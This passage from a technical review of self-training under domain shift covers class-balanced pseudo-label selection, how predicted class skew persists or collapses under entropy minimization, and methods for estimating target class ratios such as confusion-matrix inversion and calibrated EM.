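| Equal number | 50.0% | 98.9% | 50.0% | 80.6% |

Selecting equal numbers of pseudo-labels from each class gives the best result on both measures when the target is balanced. The same rule does worst on the target with only 10% positives, because it has to accept doubtful examples to find enough positives, and 39% of its positive labels are wrong. The single confidence threshold does surprisingly well on that target because a model trained on balanced data requires equally strong evidence for both classes.

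No rule is best for both targets, and the choice depends on the true class ratios. Quotas proportional to those ratios would suit either target, but we would first have to estimate the ratios.

### COAL and its benchmark

Tan and colleagues built an equal-fraction quota into COAL, a method for target domains whose images and class frequencies both differ from the source's. It keeps the most confident $k$% of examples in each predicted class, where $k$ starts at 5 and rises by 5 after each pass through the data until it reaches 30. COAL also aligns source and target features class by class and samples source batches with roughly equal numbers of each class.

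Tan and colleagues argue that a single confidence cutoff would let the classes that transfer easily dominate the selected labels. They also use the class ratios of the selected labels to estimate the true target ratios. But a quota that selects the same fraction of each predicted class reproduces the predicted ratios, so the estimate can improve only if the model's predictions improve.

They compared COAL with ten existing methods on 22 tasks. For the digits and Office-Home, they removed images so that classes common in the source were rare in the target, and vice versa. For DomainNet, a collection of photographs, clip art, paintings and sketches, they kept the natural class frequencies of 40 classes. The table gives accuracy averaged over classes. Of the ten existing methods, DANN had the highest average on all three benchmarks.

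| Dataset | Tasks | No adaptation | DANN | COAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 | 74.8% | 76.0% | 84.3% |
| Office-Home | 6 | 51.6% | 56.9% | 58.9% |
| DomainNet | 12 | 62.5% | 74.5% | 75.9% |

On the digits, eight of the ten methods did worse on average than the unadapted model. Tan and colleagues count seven such methods on Office-Home, but averaging the task results they list gives only four. On DomainNet, where the class frequencies differ less, most methods beat the unadapted model. COAL's advantage over DANN was much larger on the digits than on Office-Home or DomainNet.

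COAL was less sensitive than MCD, another method that matches features, to changes in class frequencies. On one digit task, as the change grew from nothing to its full size, COAL's accuracy fell from 93.4% to 88.1% and MCD's from 91.5% to 77.2%.

Part of this robustness comes from balanced source sampling, which all the figures above use, including those for the older methods. Without it, DANN's accuracy on the same digit task was 42.8% instead of 77.3%, and MCD's was 20.2% instead of 77.2%. COAL's accuracy hardly changed on that task, but it fell from 70.5% to 59.2% on a transfer from photographs to sketches.

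Tan and colleagues also tested COAL with parts removed on eight of the tasks. Average accuracy was 77.4% for the full method, 75.0% without feature matching and 72.2% without self-training. Self-training on the selected labels therefore contributed about five points. The test doesn't show how much of that gain comes from the quota, because it doesn't include self-training with a single cutoff for all classes.

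### Equal numbers in recent work

Lee, An and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Label Space Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation*, use equal numbers instead. They object that a top-$k$% rule still selects too many examples of common classes. Their method starts from CLIP and selects labels within each batch. With $N$ images in the batch, $n_c$ different predicted classes and $n_i$ images predicted as class $i$, the quota for that class is

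$$k_i=\min\Big(n_i,\;\frac{N}{n_c}\Big).$$

In a batch of 64 images with eight predicted classes, each class can supply up to eight labels, so a class with only three predictions supplies all three.

Lee and colleagues compared the equal-number rule with the top-$k$% rule in 16 settings, covering four datasets and four ways the source and target classes can overlap. The equal-number rule scored higher in 13, mostly by less than one point. However, all 16 scores listed for the top-$k$% rule are identical to those for a version with no selection and a different update schedule, which suggests a copying error.

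A safer comparison is with the version that has the same update schedule but no selection. Selecting equal numbers from each predicted class did better in 11 settings, worse in four and the same in one, with an average gain of about 0.2 points. The largest loss, 2.4 points, was on VisDA when only half of the source classes occurred in the target. Equal selection may do harm there because some of the predicted classes don't exist in the target.

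### Classes that are almost never predicted

These quotas all select from the model's own predictions. Suppose a target contains 1,000 trucks, but the model labels only ten images as trucks. A 20% quota keeps two of them, and the equal-number rule of Lee and colleagues keeps at most ten. At least 990 trucks therefore have either no label or a wrong one. If the model never predicts "truck", the quotas have nothing to select for that class, and class-balanced self-training has no ranking from which to set a threshold.

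Such classes occur in practice, including the four VisDA classes that Liu and colleagues' model rarely predicted. *Hard-aware Instance Adaptive Self-training for Unsupervised Cross-domain Semantic Segmentation* (2023) notes that even class-balanced thresholds tend to ignore classes with low predicted probabilities. Its method sets a separate threshold for each class in each image, so low-confidence predictions in one image aren't ranked against more confident ones in other images. This lowers the threshold for weak predictions, but the model must still predict a class for the method to select any pseudo-labels for it.

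Another option is to rank all target images by their probability of "truck", including those the model labels as something else, and take the top 200. This always fills the quota, but the labels are useful only if real trucks still rank above other images. If both clusters drift in the same direction past a fixed boundary, the ranking stays informative and its top consists mostly of trucks. But if the model relies on a feature that no longer predicts the class, the ranking may contain no information about trucks, and the quota fills with wrong labels.

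## What repeated training does to skewed pseudo-labels

When a model trains on skewed pseudo-labels and then labels the target again, the class ratios can develop in four ways:

- Recovery: the predicted ratios move towards the true ones.
- Persistence: the skew stays about the same, even if accuracy improves.
- Amplification: over-predicted classes gain still more examples.
- Collapse: the model ends up assigning nearly every input to one or a few classes.

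Ordinary self-training tends towards persistence, because a classifier learns the class ratios of its training labels whether or not those labels are correct.

### How a model inherits class ratios

Changing the constant $b_k$ in a network's last layer, the offset of class $k$, raises or lowers that class's score by the same amount for every input. With $n$ training examples and labels $y_i$, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the offset is

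$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_k}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)_k-\mathbf 1[y_i=k]\big).$$

The derivative of the loss is zero at a minimum, so the average predicted probability of class $k$ equals the share of training labels that are $k$. If the pseudo-labels are 68% cars, 24% buses and 8% trucks, the next model's probabilities average 68%, 24% and 8% on the same images, even if the true shares are 50%, 30% and 20%.

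Self-training usually includes labelled source data too. For the joint loss with pseudo-label weight $\gamma$, the condition becomes

$$\big(\bar f^{\,s}_k-\pi^s_k\big)+\gamma\,\big(\bar f^{\,t}_k-r_k\big)=0,$$

where $\bar f^{\,s}_k$ and $\bar f^{\,t}_k$ are the average probabilities of class $k$ on the source and target examples. A network that fits the source almost perfectly makes the first bracket close to zero, so the second must be close to zero as well.

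The result holds only if training can change the offsets freely, so it fails if a penalty restricts them, training stops early or the last layer is frozen. If the method trains on only some of the pseudo-labels, the model learns the ratios of those labels.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning*, found that these offsets show up in a model's predictions. They trained a model with FixMatch on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, then gave it a blank image of a single colour. Its predicted probabilities closely followed the class ratios of the training data. When they removed the offsets, the match disappeared. Their theorem is slightly weaker than this result suggests, because it equates the prediction for a blank image with the class probabilities at one point in feature space. Those probabilities match the overall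 class ratios only if that point gives no information about the class.

### How hard labels can shrink a rare class

Inheritance determines the average probability, but the next round of hard labels can still have different class ratios. In the earlier example of two overlapping classes, 10% of the examples are positive, but only 6.2% of the best hard labels are.

Suppose the next model trains on altered copies of the examples, made by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its probabilities average 6.2% on those copies, as inheritance requires. But the noise makes it uncertain near the old boundary, and it resolves most of the doubtful cases in favour of the common class again. If we use this model to relabel the original examples, and then repeat the process, the share of positive labels falls each time:

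| Round of labels | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled positive | 6.2% | 4.3% | 2.9% | 1.8% |

No domain shift is involved, and each model fits its training data as well as possible. A flexible model trained on the unaltered examples would reproduce the first set of labels, so the share would stay at 6.2%.

### A plateau on VisDA

In 2021, Liu and colleagues tracked standard self-training on the original VisDA-2017 data. The error rate of the pseudo-labels kept falling, but the total variation distance between predicted and true class ratios stayed at about 0.26. Since the error rate can never be lower than this distance, accuracy could not exceed 74% unless the distance shrank.

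Training can improve accuracy without changing the ratios if it corrects errors that cancel out. Suppose 1,000 photographs contain 180 one-way errors that turn buses and trucks into cars, plus 120 circular errors, which cancel out. Correcting all the circular errors lowers the error rate from 30% to 18%, but the distance stays at 0.18.

Inheritance plausibly explains the plateau, since a new model can learn that a particular bus isn't a truck and still predict each class as often as before. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their curve shows that error rates can fall without skew falling too, but it comes from one dataset and one type of network, so skew may not level off at 0.26 in other settings.

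### Why entropy minimization strengthens the leading class

Many test-time adaptation methods minimise entropy instead of training on a stored set of pseudo-labels. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for linear classifiers and a simplified entropy loss, minimising entropy is the same as self-training that relabels the data after every gradient step.

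For one example with class probabilities $p$ and entropy $H(p)$, a small gradient step changes the score of class $k$ in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial H(p)}{\partial z_k}=p_k\big(\ln p_k+H(p)\big).$$

Kang and Guo prove that this value is largest for the class with the highest probability. For class scores of 2, 1 and 0, the values are 0.28, −0.14 and −0.14. A step of size one raises the leading class's probability from 0.67 to 0.75, whether or not that class is correct.

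Repeated training changes the class ratios because all the examples share the same model parameters, so an update driven by some examples also changes the scores of others. If each example's scores changed independently, every prediction would become more confident but no label would change.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, the same procedure can remove or amplify skew. Two equally common clusters, A and B, start with means of −2 and 2 and drift left, while the source boundary is at 0. Entropy is high only near the boundary, so a small step that lowers average entropy moves the boundary towards a region with fewer examples.

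| Drift to the left | Mean of B after drift | Labelled A before adaptation | Movement of the boundary | Labelled A at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 65.4% | Left, into the gap between the clusters | 50% |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 84.6% | Right, past the rest of cluster B | 100% |

After the smaller drift, the boundary is still on the side of cluster B that faces the gap. After the larger drift, the densest part of B has crossed the boundary, and the nearest sparse region is on the far side of B. The turning point comes when half of B has crossed, so the model labels 75% of the examples as A.

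The collapsed solution also has lower entropy than the correct one. A few examples remain near the correct boundary, which lies in the gap between classes, but the collapsed boundary lies beyond all the data and has no examples near it. Entropy minimization reaches the correct solution only if it starts close enough to it.

### When low entropy implies collapse

Kang and Guo's second proposition connects entropy to the average probability $\bar p_{k^*}$ of a class $k^*$. If the model ranks $k^*$ first for every example in a batch, and the average entropy is $\mathcal L_{\text{ent}}$, then

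$$\bar p_{k^*}\ge e^{-\mathcal L_{\text{ent}}}.$$

An average entropy of 0.1 therefore implies that the largest predicted probability averages at least 90.5%, and an average entropy of 0.01 implies at least 99.0%. Entropy is the average of $-\ln p_k$ weighted by the probabilities $p_k$, so it can't be smaller than $-\ln$ of the largest probability, and so the largest probability is at least $e^{-H(p)}$. Because the exponential function is convex, the same bound holds for the averages over a batch.

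The condition is very strong, because a model that ranks the same class first for every example already has collapsed hard labels. The proposition shows only that its soft predictions will collapse too. Without that condition, low entropy does not imply collapse. If a model labels half a batch as cats and half as dogs with 99% confidence, the average entropy is only 0.056, but the average probability of each class is 50%.

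Kang and Guo's experiments are stronger evidence of amplification, because the models did not start out collapsed. They tested seven image–text models on CIFAR-10-C using Tent, which minimises entropy by updating only the scale and shift parameters in a network's normalisation layers. They counted a run as collapsed if one class received more than half of the predictions. Six of the seven models collapsed on at least some corruptions. The table averages over those corruptions, and the true share of every class is 10%.

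| Model | Accuracy before Tent | Accuracy with Tent | Share of the most-predicted class with Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 43.7% | 23.1% | 80.1% |
| SigLIP | 40.6% | 26.4% | 76.9% |
| EVA-CLIP | 73.8% | 44.2% | 60.7% |
| ConvNeXt-CLIP | 58.8% | 31.4% | 72.8% |
| CLIP RN50 | 35.1% | 12.1% | 95.8% |
| CLIP RN101 | 42.5% | 13.0% | 94.6% |

EVA-CLIP's error rate before adaptation averaged 26.2%, so by the error bound no class could have received more than about 36% of the predictions on average. With Tent, one class received 60.7%, so Tent must have increased the skew even though the model's initial predictions were fairly accurate.

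Entropy minimization can also work well. On the same benchmark, Tent raised CLIP ViT-B/16's average accuracy from 76.5% to 84.8% under weather effects, but lowered it from 44.7% to 24.0% under noise.

### Two hospitals and a foggy image

Nielen and colleagues counted the predicted classes again after entropy minimization with Tent. For the tissue slides, they adapted the model on 80% of the target patches and counted its predictions on the other 20%.

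| Source and target | Class | True ratio | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 2 to hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 2 to hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet to noise, level 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet to fog, level 5 | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

The total variation distance fell from 0.13 to 0.026 at hospital 4 but rose from 0.354 to 0.504 at hospital 5, where the adapted model missed every tumour patch. Similarly, the model in the fog test ended up labelling almost every photograph as a geyser. In a separate plot of one fog run, predictions concentrated on a single class within a few hundred batches.

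The hospital results resemble the one-dimensional example, where the turning point was at 75%. Real features have many dimensions and may not form two normal distributions, so 75% isn't a threshold to use in practice. But the example shows how the same procedure could help at one hospital and fail at another.

The unadapted model also seems to have retained useful information about tumours. Averaged across all pairs of hospitals, the area under its ROC curve was 97.0%, but its accuracy was only 87.4% with both classes weighted equally. The model therefore still ranked most tumour patches above normal ones, and much of the error could come from a misplaced decision boundary. Tent raised the average accuracy slightly, to 87.9%, but lowered the average area under the curve to 93.9%.

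A class that the model rarely or never predicts can recover with further training. In another ImageNet-C test, Nielen and colleagues followed ten such classes. Tent raised the predicted share of garden spiders from 0.00% to 0.10%, compared with a true share of 0.16%. The predicted share of African elephants rose only from 0.00% to 0.01%, although their true share was 0.09%.

### Is initial skew the root cause of collapse?

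Nielen and colleagues call the initial skew the root cause of collapse. Their four cases fit that claim, since the two with the largest skew collapsed and the other two did not. But the source model's accuracy also differed between cases. A separate table lists it as 92.2% at hospital 4 and 64.2% at hospital 5. Low accuracy could lead to collapse even without a large skew, and a large skew always implies low accuracy. To separate the two effects, we would need to compare models with similar accuracy but different skew.

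The 92.2% accuracy at hospital 4 also conflicts with the class ratios. A model that labels 62.8% of the patches as normal when only 49.8% are normal can be at most about 87% accurate. Either the 92.2% comes from a different model or set of patches, or one of the numbers is wrong.

Another of their experiments shows that the starting skew alone cannot determine the outcome. They used Tent to adapt a vision transformer to 15 kinds of ImageNet corruption, either separately or mixed together in one long run. Accuracy was 39.8% without adaptation, 51.9% with separate adaptation and 33.1% on the mixture. Mixing cannot make the initial skew larger than its average over the separate corruptions, because every set has the same true class ratios and opposite biases can cancel. The longer run and the changing images must therefore have mattered too. The contrast did not appear with a ResNet-50, which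 scored about 32% in both tests.

Nielen and colleagues have stronger evidence from an intervention. Tent fell to roughly 50% accuracy on many pairs of hospitals, but it didn't collapse on any pair when they gave each predicted class equal total weight in the loss. This suggests that imbalance between the predicted classes contributes to collapse. It doesn't isolate the effect of the initial imbalance, because they updated the class weights throughout adaptation and so also counteracted any skew that developed later.

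A rival explanation is that adaptation fails because of a few examples with unusually large gradients. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) therefore filters out high-entropy examples to reduce large, noisy gradients. Nielen and colleagues tested the explanation by measuring each example's gradient before adaptation, then adapting separately on groups with small, medium and large gradients. The groups gave nearly the same results, both where adaptation worked and where it failed. This is good evidence that examples with large initial gradients aren't the cause, though it doesn't rule out examples whose gradients become large during training.

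*ZeroSiam* (2025) describes two shortcuts a model can take to reduce entropy without learning anything useful. The model can scale up all its scores, which makes every prediction more confident without changing its label, or it can move all its predictions towards one dominant class. The second shortcut leads to collapse and doesn't require a large initial skew, although a skewed start could make one class likely to dominate.

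Nielen and colleagues conclude that the root cause is the merging of class clusters in feature space, and they treat skew as its effect. This is more consistent with their proposed mechanism than skew being the root cause. Their results support initial skew as a warning sign and probably a contributor, but do not establish it as the root cause.

### When self-training corrects its own mistakes

Chen, Wei and colleagues proved that self-training can succeed even when the domain shift is large. They study a linear classifier with two kinds of features. The signal features $x_1$ determine the label. The spurious features $x_2$ are correlated with the label in the source but independent of it in the target, where they follow a normal distribution with mean zero. The model's score is

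$$w_1\cdot x_1+w_2\cdot x_2,$$

and the goal is to reduce the weights $w_2$ to zero without using any target labels. The proof requires that:

- The two target classes are equally common.
- The signal features form well-separated clusters, each with a single peak and without abrupt edges.
- The source classifier is already fairly accurate on the target and relies mainly on the signal.

Under these assumptions, the size of $w_2$ falls below any chosen $\varepsilon$ after a number of steps proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. If there is only one signal feature and it is normally distributed within each class, the model converges to the best possible classifier.

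The spurious features act as random noise in the score. Chen, Wei and colleagues approximate the entropy loss of a prediction with score $t$ by $e^{-|t|}$. Suppose noise moves the score up or down by 1 with equal probability. For a fairly confident prediction with a score of 3, the noise raises the average loss from 0.050 to 0.077, so training reduces the noise. For an undecided prediction with a score of 0, the same noise lowers the loss from 1 to 0.37, so training increases it.

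The outcome depends on which effect is stronger. In this example, one undecided prediction outweighs 23 predictions with a score of 3, or about 26,000 with a score of 10, which already have almost no loss. Self-training can therefore fail even when most predictions are correct, if nearly all of them are extremely confident and the rest are undecided. The assumption about smooth clusters rules this out by ensuring that enough predictions fall in between.

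The theorem is more informative about accuracy than about class skew. In the special case with one signal feature, the classes are symmetric and the classifier has no offset, so the predicted classes are already split 50:50 before training starts. The errors that self-training removes cancel out in this split, so there is no skew to remove. The same is true of *Towards Understanding GD with Hard and Conjugate Pseudo-labels for Test-Time Adaptation* (2022), which assumes a source model better than random guessing but also studies two symmetric, equally common classes.

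The assumption about initial accuracy also mattered in Chen, Wei and colleagues' simulations on coloured digits and photographs of faces, where self-training needed a decently accurate source classifier. Liu and colleagues' earlier example violates this assumption because a misleading coordinate makes the model predict 0 for every target input. The pseudo-labels are then all the same, so training on them gives the model no reason to predict any other class.

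### Strong classes gain and weak classes lose

Average accuracy can improve while some classes get worse. *Debiased Self-Training for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) compared the accuracy of individual classes before and after FixMatch training, using a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 with four labelled images per class. Accuracy rose from 60% to 80% on some classes and fell from 15% to 0% on others. For two such classes of equal size, average accuracy would rise from 37.5% to 40%, even though the model would no longer recognise one of them.

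They attribute the divergence to the quality of the pseudo-labels. Most labels for a strong class are correct, so further training improves it. Images from a weak class mostly carry the labels of other classes, so training teaches the model to repeat those mistakes. *The Rich Get Richer* (2021) gives a similar account for subgroups of the data, in which those with high initial accuracy benefit, while those with low initial accuracy can lose accuracy.

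A class can be weak because of the choice of labelled images or pretrained network, even if it isn't inherently hard to recognise. When Chen, Jiang and colleagues chose a different set of four labelled images per class, the accuracy of the same class could change from very low to very high. Changing the pretrained network also changed which classes did well. Self-training can therefore turn chance differences in the labelled sample into lasting differences between classes.

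This experiment shows that repeated training can widen differences between classes, but it had no domain shift, so it can't show how much domain shift adds. *Hard Class Rectification for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar pattern under domain shift. Classes whose appearance changes little are easy from the start, and self-training mainly helps those that change moderately. Examples from classes that change a lot keep getting the labels of other classes, and these errors accumulate each round.

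A class's predicted ratio can still be correct after its accuracy falls to zero, but only if the model gives that label to as many images from other classes as the class has true members.

### When errors grow from round to round

*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) derives a condition under which errors grow in a simple classifier with a negative and a positive class. The classifier stores an estimated mean for each class. In every round, it moves each estimate slightly towards the average of the examples it has just assigned to that class.

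Suppose the estimated mean of the negatives has already moved 20% of the way from its true value to the true mean of the positives. If 30% of the examples labelled negative are really positive, and they are typical of their class, the average of everything labelled negative lies 30% of the way across, so the estimate moves further in the wrong direction. If only 10% are really positive, it moves back. The error grows when the share of mislabelled examples is larger than the fraction of the distance between the classes that the estimate has already moved.

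In the end state, the model labels everything negative, and the estimated mean of the negatives becomes the mean of the whole dataset. Hoang and colleagues count the disappearance of any class as collapse, even if no single class takes over. However, they set the error rate by deliberately flipping labels, so their analysis shows what rising errors do but not why they rise.

They also adapted a model to the CIFAR-10-C test set 20 times in succession with RoTTA, a method designed for changing test conditions. In the first few passes, the adapted model made fewer errors than the unadapted one, but its error rate then rose above the unadapted model's. A single pass can therefore make adaptation look successful even if longer training would do harm.

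Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain how one wrong label can affect other images. When a network trains on one image, the effect on another depends on how similarly the network responds to the two images and on the error signal from the training label. On balanced handwritten digits, a wrong pseudo-label for one image lowered the probability of the correct class for a similar one. When the training classes were imbalanced, the model came to favour the most common digit whether that pseudo-label was right or wrong. Class imbalance can therefore outweigh the quality of individual labels, but the experiment does not give a threshold at which errors start to grow.

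*ADAPT* (2025) uses an earlier bound on self-training under gradual shift to analyse malware detection, and allows the two classes to shift by different amounts. The bound multiplies the initial loss by a factor that increases with the shift, so it is higher for malware, which changes more than harmless software. *ADAPT* uses this to explain why detectors miss malware more often than they raise false alarms, which would skew predictions towards "harmless". But a higher bound does not prove that the error is higher. The bound also assumes that the class frequencies stay fixed.

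Unequal class frequencies can cause a different problem. *The Role of Pseudo-labels in Self-training Linear Classifiers* (2022) analyses repeated training on two normally distributed classes. When the classes are nearly equal in size, self-training performs almost as well as training on the true labels. When they are very unequal, the weights can become much larger than the offset after many rounds. The distance from the origin to the boundary is the size of the offset divided by the length of the weight vector, so the boundary moves towards the origin even if the correct boundary is elsewhere.

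How often the labels change also matters. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) trained language models on the most common answer among their own solutions to mathematics problems. When the current model kept producing new labels, training rewarded agreement even on wrong answers and tended towards collapse. Labels generated once, by the original model, kept training stable and gave comparable performance. These tasks have no fixed set of classes, but the same trade-off applies to a classifier. If the labels never change, later mistakes can't affect them, but each new model inherits the original skew.

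## Estimating the target class ratios without labels

Reweighting a model's outputs requires the target class ratios, as does setting quotas proportional to them. Without target labels, these ratios have to be estimated. The standard estimators start from a source-trained classifier's predictions on the target data.

### Classify and count

The simplest method, called "classify and count", is to run the classifier on every target example and use the predicted class ratios as the estimate. This estimate is biased because the classifier's errors usually don't cancel.

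With two classes, let $t$ be the true positive rate, $f$ the false positive rate and $\pi$ the true share of positives. The earlier identity for the predicted share then becomes

$$r=t\pi+f(1-\pi)=f+(t-f)\,\pi .$$

In the earlier example of two overlapping normal distributions, the model trained on a 50/50 source has $t=0.841$ and $f=0.159$. It would label 15.9% of a target as positive if there were no positives, and each percentage point of real positives adds 0.68 points to the predicted share. Counting predicted positives therefore gives the correct ratio only when half the target is positive. On the target with 10% positives it gives 22.7%, and collecting more unlabelled examples would not bring that figure closer to 10%.

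### Inverting the confusion matrix

Under label shift, $t$ and $f$ are the same in both domains. We can measure them on labelled source data and solve the equation for the true share:

$$\pi=\frac{r-f}{t-f}=\frac{0.227-0.159}{0.841-0.159}=0.10 .$$

Lipton and colleagues use the same correction for any number of classes and call it Black Box Shift Estimation. If $C$ is the confusion matrix with one row per true class, the predicted ratios are $r=C^{\top}\pi$, so

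$$\hat\pi=(C^{\top})^{-1}r .$$

For the classifier with circular errors, which predicted 32.6% cars, 26.4% buses and 41% trucks, solving these three equations recovers the true ratios of 20%, 30% and 50%.

The method has three conditions:

- The label shift assumption holds.
- Every class in the target also occurs in the source.
- The confusion matrix is invertible, so different class ratios always produce different predicted ratios.

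The classifier doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated. Lipton and colleagues measure the confusion matrix on source examples held out from training, because a network makes fewer errors on examples it has already learned. A matrix with too few errors would make the correction too small.

### Weak classifiers and regularization

Even when the matrix is invertible, the estimates can be poor, because the correction divides by $t-f$ and so magnifies random variation in the counts. With 1,000 target examples, the standard error of the estimate in the two-normal example is about 1.9 percentage points. For a weaker classifier with $t=0.55$ and $f=0.45$, it would be about 16 points. If 10% of the target were positive, this classifier would give a negative estimate about a quarter of the time.

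Lipton and colleagues give a bound for the general case. Let $w_k=\pi_k/\pi^s_k$ be the ratio of target to source frequency for class $k$, and let $\hat w$ be its estimate. With $n$ held-out source examples, $m$ target examples and $K$ classes, with high probability

$$\|\hat w-w\|^2\le\frac{c}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2\log n}{n}+\frac{K\log m}{m}\right).$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix that gives the share of source examples with each combination of true and predicted class. If the classifier can't distinguish two classes at all, $\sigma$ is zero. For a perfect classifier, $\sigma$ equals the frequency of the rarest source class, so a rare class makes the estimate less reliable even then.

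When the matrix can't be inverted, Lipton and colleagues suggest using soft predictions, which may still separate the classes, or merging classes that the model confuses. After merging, the frequencies of those classes can't be estimated separately, but the estimates for the other classes can still be good. When $\sigma$ falls below a chosen limit, their procedure for retraining a classifier assumes that class frequencies haven't changed.

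*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* describes Regularized Learning under Label Shifts (RLLS) as adding a penalty on $\|w-1\|$, the distance between the estimated class ratios $w$ and their value of 1 when class frequencies are unchanged. The penalty pulls the estimate towards the source class frequencies, which reduces random variation but can underestimate a large shift.

*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) tested the penalty on photographs of retinas with five grades of diabetic eye disease. Healthy eyes made up 73% of the source photographs and 90% of those in one target. With 500 examples for estimating the matrix, the penalty reduced the median squared error in $w$ from 0.319 to 0.051. On CIFAR-10 with 8,000 examples, it made almost no difference.

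### Expectation-maximization

Saerens and colleagues use the model's probabilities instead of only its labels. Reweighting those probabilities requires the target ratios, but averaging correctly reweighted probabilities gives the target ratios. Their method therefore alternates between the two:

1. Start by assuming that the target ratios equal the source ratios.
2. Reweight the probabilities of every target example using the current ratios.
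3. Average the reweighted probabilities of each class across the target. These averages are the new ratios.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when the ratios no longer change.

This is an instance of expectation-maximization (EM), a general procedure for fitting models with unobserved quantities, here the target labels. In the two-normal example, the estimated share of positives starts at 50%, falls to 28.0% and then 18.6%, reaches 11.4% after five rounds, and converges to the correct 10%.

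Each round makes the observed target inputs at least as probable under the estimated ratios as they were before. Alexandari and colleagues proved that the logarithm of this probability is a concave function of the ratios, so any local maximum is a global one. This addresses an earlier warning by Saerens and colleagues that the procedure might stop at a local maximum.

Saerens and colleagues compared EM with the inversion on their artificial dataset, training on equal numbers of the two classes and averaging over ten runs.

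| True share of the first class | EM estimate | Inversion estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 66.8% | 64.8% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% |

Both methods underestimated large changes. The inversion underestimated them more, probably in part because Saerens and colleagues measured the confusion matrix on the training set. But the estimates were still useful. When the true share was 10%, reweighting with the EM estimate gave an accuracy of 93.6%, almost as high as reweighting with the true ratios.

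They also described a test of whether the ratios have changed, which compares how probable the target inputs are under the old and new ratios. It detected a change in all ten runs at every altered ratio and in none of the runs at 50%.

### Why EM needs calibrated probabilities

EM treats the model's probabilities as correct for the source. The overconfident version of the two-normal model doubles every difference in scores but has the same predicted labels and source error rates, so the inversion still gives 10%. EM instead settles at about 16%.

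When a model has the same confidence for every prediction, EM is equivalent to inversion with that confidence in place of the measured accuracy. If that confidence is 84.1%, the model's real accuracy on each class, EM estimates 10% positives. If it is 95%, EM estimates 19.7%.

*A Unified View* proves that, under label shift, EM converges to the true class ratios as the target sample grows if three more conditions hold. Every target class must occur in the source, the soft confusion matrix must be invertible, and the model must be calibrated for the full vector of class probabilities, not just for each class separately. This means that among source examples with the same predicted vector, the actual class frequencies must match that vector.

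Temperature scaling often doesn't meet this standard. Alexandari and colleagues found that after scaling, a network's average probability for a class could still differ from the class's true frequency, even without any shift. EM averages probabilities, so an error that affects many examples in the same direction remains in the result.

Bias-corrected temperature scaling fits a constant for each class in addition to the temperature. Choosing these constants to minimize cross-entropy makes the average predicted probability of each class match its frequency in the calibration data, just as fitting the bias terms in a network's last layer does for the training data.

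Alexandari and colleagues also changed how the source ratios for EM are calculated. They average the model's probabilities over held-out source data instead of counting the true labels, so that EM returns the source ratios when nothing has shifted. Averaging may not always be better, however. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* found that counting the true labels gave better estimates, including for uncalibrated models, where Alexandari and colleagues had found that counting did harm.

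### How the estimators compare

Alexandari and colleagues tested the methods by resampling CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so the label shift assumption held exactly. The table gives the median squared error in $w$, multiplied by 1,000, for very uneven target ratios. All three methods use soft predictions.

| Dataset | Calibration | EM | Inversion | RLLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 7.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
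| CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 6.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | Bias-corrected | 0.22 | 1.04 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 1,716 | 443 | 288 |
| CIFAR-100 | Temperature scaling | 305 | 330 | 227 |
| CIFAR-100 | Bias-corrected | 116 | 304 | 236 |

EM was by far the worst of the three methods without calibration. Calibration with bias correction made it the best, although RLLS did slightly better on CIFAR-100 when the class frequencies had changed only a little. *A Unified View* attributes calibrated EM's advantage to the information that the inversion discards when it summarises all predictions in one matrix.

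*Incremental Prior Update* (2026) first counts the labels of the most confident predictions. It then takes the other examples in order of decreasing confidence, reweights each one using the counts so far, and adds its new label to the counts. Finally, it reweights and counts the whole target set once more. The next table gives the average squared error in $w$ on CIFAR-10, again multiplied by 1,000. All methods except counting use bias-corrected calibration.

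| Change in class frequencies | Counting | RLLS | EM | Incremental method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 50.1 | 4.66 | 3.16 | 2.07 |
| Small | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.15 | 0.33 |

Correcting the counts is clearly worthwhile after a large change, but after a small one, plain counting did about as well as the two older corrections, because their random errors roughly offset the benefit of removing the bias.

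The incremental method assumes that the classifier is accurate and confident about most examples. It counts hard labels, and these counts underestimate rare classes where classes overlap, so the method may do worse on datasets that are more difficult than CIFAR-10.

Better ratio estimates don't always improve the pseudo-labels for every class. In the 2026 experiments, when the class frequencies changed greatly, reweighting with the estimated ratios slightly raised accuracy but considerably lowered the average recall across classes. The reweighted model wrongly predicted rare classes less often, but it also missed more real examples of them.

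*Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Lee, Ma and Zhao, 2025) estimates the ratio of target to source label frequencies in stages, starting from a guess, and aims for the smallest possible variance in large samples. The method also handles continuous labels, such as measurements. Like the incremental method, it requires the distribution of inputs for each label to be the same in both domains.

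### When the inputs change as well

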